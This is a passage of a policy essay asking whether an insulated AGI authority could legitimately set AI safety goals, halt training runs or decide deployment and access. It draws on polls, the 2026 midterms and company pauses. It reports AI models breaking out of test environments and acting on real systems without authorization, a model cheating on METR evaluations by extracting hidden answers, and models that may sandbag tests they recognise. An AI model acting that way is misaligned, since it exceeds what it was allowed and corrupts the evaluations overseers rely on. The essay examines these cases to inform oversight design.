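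Tucker wants a legislature with several goals to rank them, and poll respondents rank safety above speed. But an authority that followed this ranking strictly would have to give up any benefit, however large, to remove any risk, however small. Few of the people who want cures would accept that. They need the authority to consider how much risk is worth taking for a given benefit, and none of these polls measured that.

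Foreign rivals complicate the ranking further. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% would keep safety rules even if they slowed development, at least 59% must hold both views. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that voters in March 2025 also wanted both, and that most chose safety when they had to choose. An authority still couldn't determine from that preference whether to hold back a model for three months or three years while a Chinese company continues.

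The parties also differ more here. The Associated Press reports that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that competing with countries like China is highly important. In Fox News's May poll, voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone.

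### Who do people want in charge?

Pollsters get very different answers depending on how they ask this question. Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) surveyed 2,840 voters and found that more chose AI companies than the government. Fox News offered a different list in December 2025 and found that no option had the support of even a third of voters.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
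|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test AI before release (several answers allowed) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should write the rules (several answers allowed) | Government 54%, companies together 53%, each company for itself 16% |
| AI Policy Institute | Who should lead on safety standards | Government 62%, companies 24% |
| Verasight | Who should be responsible for AI safety | Companies 43%, government 28%, an independent third party 26% |
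| Fox News, 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |

Some of these results only seem to conflict. People can hold a carmaker responsible for the safety of its cars and still want somebody else to crash-test them, so the Verasight result is compatible with strong support for outside testing. Support for independent experts is also highest when the question is about testing, and Gallup did not offer experts as an option for who should write the rules.

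That support for experts may partly reflect distrust of politicians. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. People who think politicians will do a task badly may prefer to give it to experts, even if they don't believe it should be the experts' job.

Experiments on other subjects help show how much weight such support deserves. *Legitimizing Agencies* asked Americans to judge policies after reading different accounts of how an agency had made them, and found that politically insulated experts made the policies seem more legitimate. Vittori et al. (2024) gave Italians descriptions of decisions on divisive policies. The Italians liked referendums best, but they also favoured consulting experts before parliament decided, which leaves the decision with elected politicians.

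*Parliament, people or technocrats?* used experiments in Germany, Switzerland and Britain to study when people want to take a decision away from parliament. Their preferences depended partly on how close their views were to those of the experts. If AI is similar, some of the 72% who want independent testers expect those testers to share their worries, and might change their minds if the testers approved a model they feared. A body that voters cannot remove needs the consent of people who dislike its decisions, and polls taken before it has made any decisions cannot show whether it would have that consent.

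### Will the agreement last?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on two interviews with the same 1,241 adults, about four months apart. The share of all respondents who said the government had done too little to regulate AI hardly changed, from 65% to 68%, while opposition to a new data centre nearby rose from 49% to 61%. People's expectations of AI's effect on the country were about as consistent between interviews as their reports of how often they used AI, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.66, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

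But four months is a short time, and there are signs of larger swings in opinion. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled toward AI after two years of warming to it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that reading about deceptive uses of AI in elections made people more willing to halt its development. Among people who had not read about them, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban. By late 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. About three-quarters of Democrats told Associated Press pollsters that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The questions differ, but the reversal suggests that the parties do not yet have settled positions on AI.

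Follesdal and Hix raised this difficulty about agreement that no party has contested. Partisan differences on the AI Policy Institute's main safety questions are only a few points, and the institute calls them negligible. But in the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Part of that gap may reflect what people think of a Republican administration. The gap could widen if Republican politicians begin to argue regularly that safety rules help China.

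### What the midterms showed

AI became an election issue in November 2026. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

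Someone who objects to the noise of a data centre may have no view on superintelligence, so this opposition should not be read as a verdict on AGI. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, described by The Conversation, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while 13% broadly distrusted AI and its makers. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules.

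Voters also cared about other issues. CBS News (2026) describes the election as clearly a referendum on President Trump, in which voters' poor view of the economy hurt his party. The results show that politicians can lose votes by seeming too close to the AI industry. That gives the new Congress a reason to act on AI, but the results don't show whether it should ban AGI, license it or only test it.

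### Congress and the president

The politicians who would have to write an AGI authority's mandate disagree as well. From January 2027 Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants the AI race slowed, says Trump opposes any binding AI regulation. Wiblin thinks a strong bill would be hard to pass over Trump's veto. An override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted for it, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

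Democrats are also divided, with proposals ranging from a permanent ban on superintelligence to supervised development. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

In the United States, the "principal" that delegates power is a House, a Senate and a president, whom voters choose at different times. Theories of delegation often treat the principal as one person. Trump can claim a mandate from his victory in 2024 and Democrats from theirs in 2026, and neither claim cancels the other. Under the Constitution, Congress and the president make binding choices together by passing a law, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. Until a law passes, an insulated body has no instruction to follow.

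Disagreement would also make it harder to put pressure on an AGI authority once it existed, as Lohmann's study of the Bundesbank suggests. If its mandate were vague, the authority could make a momentous decision that both Congress and the president disliked, and the decision could stand because they could not agree on a replacement. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president might still be able to dismiss the authority's leaders, in which case Congress would have created a body that only the president could control.

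### Is disagreement a reason to delegate?

One could conclude that elected politicians must settle the purpose of an AGI authority before they insulate it from voters, or that a country whose politicians cannot agree needs a neutral body to decide for them. While Congress and the president argue, AI companies go on deciding what to build, and voters like having no rules least of all the options. Majone similarly defends the European Central Bank's freedom to set its own goal.

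The comparison with Europe is weak, because he was making up for the EU's lack of an economic government, and the United States has a government that can legislate on AI. A neutral body would not get around the deadlock, since creating one takes the same votes as any other law. If politicians who disagree about the purpose vote to create it anyway, each side is probably hoping that the body will later take its view, and the result could be another Federal Housing Finance Agency.

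Neutrality also has no clear meaning for some of these questions. Experts with no party loyalty can be neutral about whether a model helps people make a pathogen, but if they had to decide whether AGI should ever be built, they would have to side either with the people who say never or with those who would allow it after proof of safety. The people they decided against could not vote them out.

The first conclusion is therefore better for the unsettled questions, though a narrow vote in Congress would not settle them in Tucker's sense. A bill to permit AGI that passed by two votes would be law, but half the country might still reject its purpose. That is a reason to give the task to officials whom the next government can direct or dismiss. Congress can delegate testing without waiting for agreement on AGI, because both parties' voters already want much the same thing on testing.

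A public inquiry could help find out what citizens want from AGI. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, AI developers, independent experts and public-interest groups, which would make its first report within six months. It would advise Congress and leave the decisions to elected politicians. Her four questions for the commission concern the government's role and capabilities, developers' duties, information sharing and alliances with other countries. She assumes that America should keep its lead in AI, and does not ask the commission whether AGI should be built or how much risk people would accept for its benefits. Unless Congress added those questions, the commission could design an authority in detail without finding out what citizens want it to achieve.

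## Could an insulated body decide whether a model may be trained?

Voters in both parties say they want safety before speed, but a government may find it hard to act on that wish. A promise to stop dangerous training runs is easy to make while nobody is close to building a dangerous system. By the time a company is ready to start such a run, it has paid for the data centre, and a rival may be only months behind. Politicians then have strong reasons to let the run go ahead, and this is the best argument for an insulated AGI authority.

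### Why companies have to believe the promise

Suppose a company is building a $20 billion data centre for a training run in two years. Safety research costing $3 billion would make the run acceptable, but only if it starts now. The government has promised to refuse the run if the company skips the research, and a refusal would make the data centre worthless. If the company thinks the chance that the government will keep its promise is below 15%, it expects to lose less by skipping the research than by paying for it.

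If the company skips the research, the government must decide two years later whether to refuse the run, which would waste $20 billion and help the company's rivals, or permit it and expose everyone to the danger. Permitting it would also lead the next company to expect permission too. If a body with no reason to give way made the decision instead, the company would pay for the research, and the body might never have to refuse a run.

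### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026.

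Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model (roughly, one that could fit two years of AI progress into a single year) in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that their models are safe and it cannot yet match them. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor.

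Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would do more harm than good. But outsiders cannot rely for long on a promise the company is free to rewrite, and Anthropic lists three further revisions of the policy by the end of May. The company would prefer that third parties govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

A public authority could stop every American developer at once, so that none would fall behind another by being careful. But a cabinet secretary could do this just as well as an insulated board. The board has an advantage only if the secretary would give in to pressure, and the behaviour of companies doesn't show that a secretary would.

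There is little direct evidence on whether governments would keep a promise to stop a dangerous training run, because no American government has yet made one. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the order was reversed in January 2025. President Trump had just taken office, so the government was dropping its predecessor's policy rather than breaking its own promise. The commitment problem is therefore plausible for governments but better documented for companies. An American authority, insulated or not, also could not bind a Chinese developer.

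### Pauses and restarts in 2026

Companies stopped some training voluntarily in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring its models uses about 20% as much computing power as running them.

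OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under safety requirements it had set itself, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had also delayed Astra's release, and a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company informed the administration voluntarily. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It resumed on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

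Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models being tested without their usual cyber safeguards reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by September.

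These pauses show that companies will sometimes accept delays for safety. But they lasted only weeks and followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies. Each company also decided for itself when its precautions were good enough. The public learned that OpenAI had resumed training 22 days after it did so, too late for anyone to object.

### A board with binding power

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that an act of Congress give a civilian board of technical experts, rather than the developers, the power to approve or forbid training a large model at a new level of computing power. Her proposal is for a scenario in which the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its control, though she takes no position on whether it should. The board would also control some uses of models inside the project, such as speeding up research.

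The project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its next use. They would do so before and after the main training, before the project uses the model internally, and whenever they want to give the model access to more systems or data. Each time, the project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

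Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an example for the board's membership. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. But expertise is harder to recognise in AI than in nuclear safety. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how experts perceived the risk. Whoever decides what counts as expertise therefore partly decides how cautious the board will be. A legislature may want an unusually cautious board, just as Rogoff wanted an unusually conservative central banker, but it should choose one openly.

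Other proposals would give an insulated body less power over training. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Verma, Salha and colleagues, proposes an agency with independence like the Federal Reserve's that would certify systems for deployment but leave companies free to train them, so as not to slow innovation. Such an agency could not have stopped the tests in which OpenAI's unreleased models escaped.

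The Sanders–Casar bill would give a cabinet secretary the power to approve training, set the threshold for advanced AI and inspect developers' data centres, according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026). People who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

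An insulated body should not be given all of these powers. If it moved the threshold for advanced AI, it would change who needed permission to train a model and therefore who risked prison. One of Tucker's design precepts, which Money and Banking reprints, is that an independent agency should not be able to create or frame criminal laws.

### No monthly figure for catastrophic risk

Legislators can check a central bank's work against a monthly inflation figure, but nobody can observe the risk of an AI catastrophe this way. The nearest substitutes are measurements of what models can do, and even those can fail badly.

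In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

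| Scoring of attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, 11,400 hours is nearly six years of work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

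Suppose Congress had told an agency to forbid training a successor to any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. The agency would have let OpenAI continue under METR's usual method, but stopped it under either of the others. It could have decided the case by choosing how to score cheating and still told Congress that it had followed the law. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Nobody could hold a central bank to a 2% inflation target if measured inflation could be either 2% or 48%, depending on how statisticians treated one kind of purchase.

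Congress could write the scoring method into the law, but no method is obviously right. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability to do software work. Counting it as a failure ignores the model's ability to get around restrictions, which may matter more for safety.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but legislators could not derive it from the measurement and would have to trust METR's judgement. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal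 oversight. A law could give testers the right to publish without the developer's approval.

Better behaviour can also be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that people had noticed the model's cheating and concealment, since this suggested that they would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. If recorded misbehaviour fell from 6% of tests to 2%, an AI agency might have made progress or might be failing to detect more of the misbehaviour, so the figure would be a less reliable measure of progress than inflation is for a central bank.

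Developers have similar difficulties with their own tests. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials provide better evidence but take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its cybersecurity incidents.

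A good safety record would not prove that an AI agency was careful, because a lax one, like a lax bank regulator, could easily go ten years without a catastrophe.

### How Tucker would measure financial stability

Bank regulators also have to prevent disasters that legislators seldom see. In a 2018 lecture, Tucker described bank supervision as a "trust us" regime, because supervisors keep the condition of individual banks secret and legislators cannot judge the supervisors' work until a bank fails. He proposes defining the goal as resilience, meaning the financial system can keep providing its core services under stress. Elected politicians would decide or approve how resilient the system must be, and regulators would make banks meet that standard. Legislators could then judge the regulators by tests of the banks' strength, without waiting for a crisis.

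A legislature could set a similar standard for the places where companies train AI. For example, it could require that a training environment contain a model through a fixed number of attempts by outside experts to get it out, and that staff be able to stop a run within five minutes. It could also require an emergency plan, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does before it licenses a power plant. Other experts could check whether a site meets each requirement.

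The comparison with banks is limited because a bank's managers may hide bad loans, but a loan cannot react to a stress test. Hastings-Woodhouse notes evidence that AI models can distinguish testing from deployment and may deliberately do worse on tests. A training environment that can contain today's model may also fail to contain a more capable model trained in it. Passing the test would show that the company had taken certain precautions, but not how likely a catastrophe remained.

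Money and Banking finds the argument for independent financial regulators compelling, even though their goal is hard to monitor and some of their tools are unfinished. An AI authority could likewise be worth having before its measurements are perfect. But a legislature can replace a failed regulator and tighten the rules after a banking crisis, and it might not have that chance after the worst kind of AI catastrophe. It therefore has more reason to check the AI authority's work beforehand.

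### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Even with perfect measurements of a model's risks and benefits, people could disagree about whether to train it. Suppose everyone agreed that an AI system had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a billion deaths. The expected number of deaths would be 100,000 a year, although in almost every year nobody would die. Suppose also that the system's medical research would save 150,000 lives a year. Someone who counted only expected deaths would allow the system. Someone who thought a billion deaths at once were much worse than a billion deaths spread over many years might refuse it. So might someone who objected to imposing the risk on people in other countries who had no say.

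Experts can improve the estimate of each number in this example, but their expertise does not settle which of these people is right. The US National Research Council drew a similar distinction in a 1983 report on government risk assessment. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that risk assessment describes a risk as accurately as possible, while risk management involves value judgements about which dangers to accept. Mixing the two can distort people's view of the risk and make the assessment seem less legitimate. She would therefore have a separate team estimate the risks of the AGI project.

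She would nevertheless let her board decide how much risk is acceptable, which would give it goal independence, like a central bank that chooses its own inflation target. She wants the board to handle only technical safety and leave strategy to others, but concedes that no clear line separates the two. For instance, fear of falling behind an adversary could influence how much risk the board tolerates.

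The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a precedent for letting experts choose the acceptable risk. It requires designers to show that a reactor would have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. If a meltdown would kill 1,000 people, that limit allows 0.1 expected deaths a year from each reactor. The same limit for an AI accident that would kill a billion people would allow a million times as many. To match the reactor's expected deaths, the AI developer would have to show that the chance of such an accident was below 1 in 10 billion a year. Choosing the limit for a reactor may be a small enough decision to leave to a commission, but adopting the same limit for AGI would be one of the largest decisions a government could make.

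### Can legislators leave the gaps to experts?

Defenders of expert discretion can reply that every law leaves gaps and that somebody has to fill them. Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to keep utility charges "just and reasonable" without defining those words. American courts have accepted such laws if they contain an "intelligible principle", and treat the agencies' rules as filling in the details. Defenders can also argue that AI changes too fast for Congress to keep up. Anthropic, which can amend its own policy whenever its board agrees, changed it four times between February and May.

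This reply is persuasive about tests and procedures. If models learn to cheat on a test, experts should be able to replace it without asking Congress, because the acceptable level of risk stays the same. But if the authority raised that level from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, it would accept another 900,000 expected deaths a year in the earlier example, which is too large a change to call a detail. Tucker wants courts to revive stricter limits on vague delegation, but only for independent agencies, so that these agencies could not make long-term trade-offs or decide what their own mission required.

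Congress would have to choose the board's voting rule as carefully as the risk limit, because experts disagree widely about the risk. Suppose Congress set the limit at 1 in 10,000 and the five members of a board estimated the risk of a training run at 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Three of them would think the run was within the limit, so a simple majority would permit it. If the law required four votes, the board would refuse. It would also refuse if the law required it to average the estimates, because the average is about 1 in 450, which is 22 times the limit.

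It would also have to assign the burden of proof. Hastings-Woodhouse would forbid the project to proceed until its engineers had made a convincing safety case. She acknowledges that nobody can yet make a full case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. If opponents of a run had to prove that it was dangerous, the same lack of evidence would let it go ahead. While the science is this uncertain, the burden of proof may determine the outcome in more cases than the number does.

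Foreign competition also raises the question of who may allow a run that exceeds the law's risk limit. Suppose the limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a domestic run has a 1-in-5,000 chance, and a foreign company will soon start a similar run with a 1-in-1,000 chance. The domestic developer could argue that its run adds little to the danger the world already faces, or even reduces it by helping safety research. Anthropic's policy allows this kind of argument but requires the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on it. A country has at least as much reason to leave such a decision to its elected leaders.

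### Emergency stops

An authority that suspects an immediate danger cannot wait for Congress to vote. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once through a designated colleague, as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. A longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume. The president could also order a halt. She recognises that an employee might use this power for sabotage, but thinks that requiring senior approval within about an hour would limit the damage.

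A needless two-week halt to a training run delays the project and wastes money, but a mistaken decision to continue could do permanent harm. This favours letting an insulated body stop a run on incomplete evidence. Yet if the body could renew its emergency order indefinitely, it could impose a ban that no legislature had passed. Requiring elected politicians to approve every extension would prevent that, but it would expose the decision to the same temptation to give way that was a reason for using an insulated body.

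A law could reduce this conflict by making a halt based only on suspicion expire after a few weeks unless elected officials extended it. If the developer had failed a safety standard set by law, the halt would last until the developer met the standard or elected officials openly overrode it. Tucker adds that an agency should consult key elected representatives before using a legal power in a way they never contemplated. For an AGI authority, such a use might include halting every large training run in the country at once.

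### Applying the six tests

Deciding whether a company may train a model involves several tasks, and they do not all pass the delegation tests:

| Test | Testing models | Applying a limit set by law | Ordering a short emergency stop | Choosing the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Settled purpose | Yes | Yes, if the law has broad support | Yes | No |
| 2. Clear, measurable goal | Partly | Only for standards outsiders can check | Partly, since others can review the reasons afterwards | No |
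| 3. Commitment problem | Yes, since bad results may be unwelcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Working tools | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the authority can reach the data centre | No, since expertise cannot settle it |
| 5. No big political choice | Yes | Yes, if the law settles the burden of proof and how to treat foreign rivals | Yes, if the order soon expires | No |
| 6. Answerable body | Yes, with a suitable statute | Yes, with a suitable statute | Yes, with a suitable statute | Yes, with a suitable statute |

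Testing is the easiest task to delegate, because it doesn't prohibit anything by itself and other experts can try to reproduce the results. An insulated body could also refuse a training run that failed a containment standard like the one above, since outsiders could check whether it had applied the standard correctly. A refusal based on a danger that nobody can yet measure reliably would be harder to justify, because legislators could not tell whether the body had been prudent or wrong. Then the body could publish its estimate of the risk and leave the decision to an official whom the elected government can dismiss.

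## Do the stakes of deployment and access rule out delegation?

An insulated body can test models or enforce a containment standard without deciding who should be better off, but releasing AGI is harder to separate from that decision. A system able to do most cognitive work would probably lower the pay of some people who now do that work, raise the profits of firms that use it well, and weaken employees whose managers could replace them. Whoever controls access also decides who gains first. If these choices are redistributive, Majone and Tucker would leave them to elected politicians, and no insulated body could legitimately decide whether to deploy AGI or who may use it.

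### Who used the new models first

The claim about access has the best evidence, because AI companies already choose who gets new models first. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get access within days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*.

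Astra refuses some requests for help with hacking, but selected firms can use models that refuse fewer. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes two tiers of Daybreak, whose partners include IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare. The Blue tier offers general-purpose models set up for defensive work, and the Red tier offers models trained to find and exploit security flaws. In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber for a limited number of Red customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the company says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even those that Astra does not refuse.

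Google did much the same with Gemini 4 Argon. At its launch on 30 September, only organisations that Google had vetted could use it, and Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* notes that they could not resell or share their access. About two weeks later, Google opened the model to developers and paying subscribers, but not to free users, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Developers pay $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens, and both prices double after 30 November. A firm that uses a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month would pay $4,000 in November and $8,000 in December.

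There are good safety reasons for some of these restrictions, since defenders need time to repair flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Everyone who uses Firefox benefits from the repairs. But a security company inside the programme can also sell a service that its rivals outside cannot match. Some security researchers complain that even the Blue tier is too limited and leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who strip the safeguards from freely downloadable models.

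The stakes have been modest so far. Argon's ordinary customers waited two weeks, and they had an alternative in Astra. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that the two have the same score on one composite index of AI ability. These releases show that someone has to choose who goes first, but not how much a head start with AGI would be worth, which would depend on how long it lasted and whether anyone else had a comparable system.

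### What has happened to jobs

The evidence that AI is already changing who gets work is more mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

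Employers produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, and did not dismiss many more or cut base pay. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it for help with tasks they do themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

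Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment when the class of 2026 left college. They used a government survey to follow people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared June, July and August with earlier summers. The group's unemployment rate did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one raised the rate by nearly two points but did not change the conclusion.

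They did find some sign that unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation can be done remotely. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming also suspects remote work, because junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT appeared.

Both studies could be right about what they measured. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop adds to the payroll gap but is not unemployed. The payroll study also includes young workers without degrees. According to that study, the government survey is too small to measure such specific groups precisely.

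Neither study can show what AGI would do to jobs. Experienced workers may have been protected so far because much of what they know comes from practice and is not written down, but AGI might be able to do that work too. On the other hand, earlier waves of technology ended with people still in work and earning more. The studies also track the gradual spread of many AI tools, while an authority would have to judge the effect of releasing one system.

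Total employment in the payroll sample rose by about 6% over the period, so such an authority would have missed the young workers who lost ground if it had watched only the total. But the case for expecting large effects from AGI rests mainly on what AGI could do. If a machine could do most office work for less than people cost, wages and profits would be very unlikely to stay as they are, though nobody can yet say with confidence which groups would lose or how much.

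### One gain, three ways to divide it

Suppose a country's law firms draft a million contracts a year for $1,000 each, which just covers their costs. AGI cuts the cost to $600 per contract, including the cost of running the system, because the firms need 4,000 fewer junior lawyers on salaries of $100,000. Those lawyers all find other work at $75,000. The number of contracts stays the same.

If every firm may use AGI at cost, competition brings the price down to $600 per contract and clients save $400 million. If only one firm may use it, that firm can charge just under $1,000, take the whole market and keep the $400 million. If every firm may use it but must pay a $400 computing fee per contract, the price stays at $1,000 and the $400 million goes to whoever collects the fee, assumed in the table to be the government.

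| Yearly gain or loss, in millions | All firms, at cost | One firm, at cost | All firms, with a public fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | +$400 | $0 | $0 |
| Owners of the chosen firm | $0 | +$400 | $0 |
| Taxpayers | $0 | $0 | +$400 |
| Junior lawyers | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Total | +$300 | +$300 | +$300 |

A mandate to maximise the total gain gives an official no reason to prefer one of these arrangements over another, although the choice would matter a great deal to clients, owners and taxpayers. Better forecasts would not help, because everyone in the example already knows what will happen. The junior lawyers lose $25,000 each in every case, so their complaint is about deployment, not access.

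### Chosen, large, reversible

The three questions about central banks' distributive effects help to separate decisions about deployment from decisions about access.

| Decision | Chosen or incidental? | How large? | Reversible? | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model to all | Incidental, if the body considers only safety | Possibly very large, if the model is AGI | Only partly, once firms have reorganised around it | The body may judge safety, if the legislature has authorised the wider effects |
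| Release it only to selected firms | Chosen, unless criteria in law select them | Large for those firms and their rivals | Access can widen later, but rivals may have closed | The legislature sets the criteria and the body applies them |
| Price or ration computing time | Chosen | Depends on how scarce it is | Prices can change quickly, but lost time is gone | The legislature sets the priorities and says who receives the money |

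The argument against delegation is weakest for decisions about whether a model is safe enough for everyone. A medicines regulator that approves a new drug may ruin the maker of an older one, but few people think a legislature should vote on every drug. The regulator would have approved the drug whoever made it. An AGI authority could say the same about its safety decisions, but AGI could disrupt most markets, while a drug usually disrupts only one. Under the rule for large effects that are hard to reverse, the legislature would have to approve the release of AGI in principle, knowing roughly who might lose, before the authority ruled on any particular system.

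Selective release is harder to defend as a by-product of safety. Suppose the authority lets only firms with excellent security hold a powerful model, to prevent theft. This rule will usually favour large companies, even though it sounds neutral. If smaller firms could use the model just as safely in a shared secure facility, excluding them would be a choice to favour the large firms.

Rationing computing time is even less of a purely technical question. If there is enough for a thousand large projects and five thousand apply, the authority could hold an auction, run a lottery, or put hospitals and schools first. An auction favours those with the most money, a lottery gives a cancer laboratory the same chance as an advertising agency, and a list of priorities requires someone to decide what matters most.

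### How organs and medicines are rationed

If distributive choices could never be delegated, some familiar institutions would have to be abolished. In the United States, private organisations under federal contract run a national network that matches donated organs with patients. The 1984 law that provided for the network also banned the sale of organs, so patients cannot outbid one another. Federal rules require the network to base its policies on sound medical judgement and to make the best use of the organs it has. For livers, it ranks patients largely by a score that predicts how soon they will die without a transplant.

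The score leaves some disputes about values unresolved, because the sickest patient may gain fewer years from a new liver than a healthier one would. When the network replaced its regional boundaries for livers with a distance-based system, hospitals that expected to receive fewer organs sued. The health secretary oversees the network, but Congress does not vote on which patient gets the next liver.

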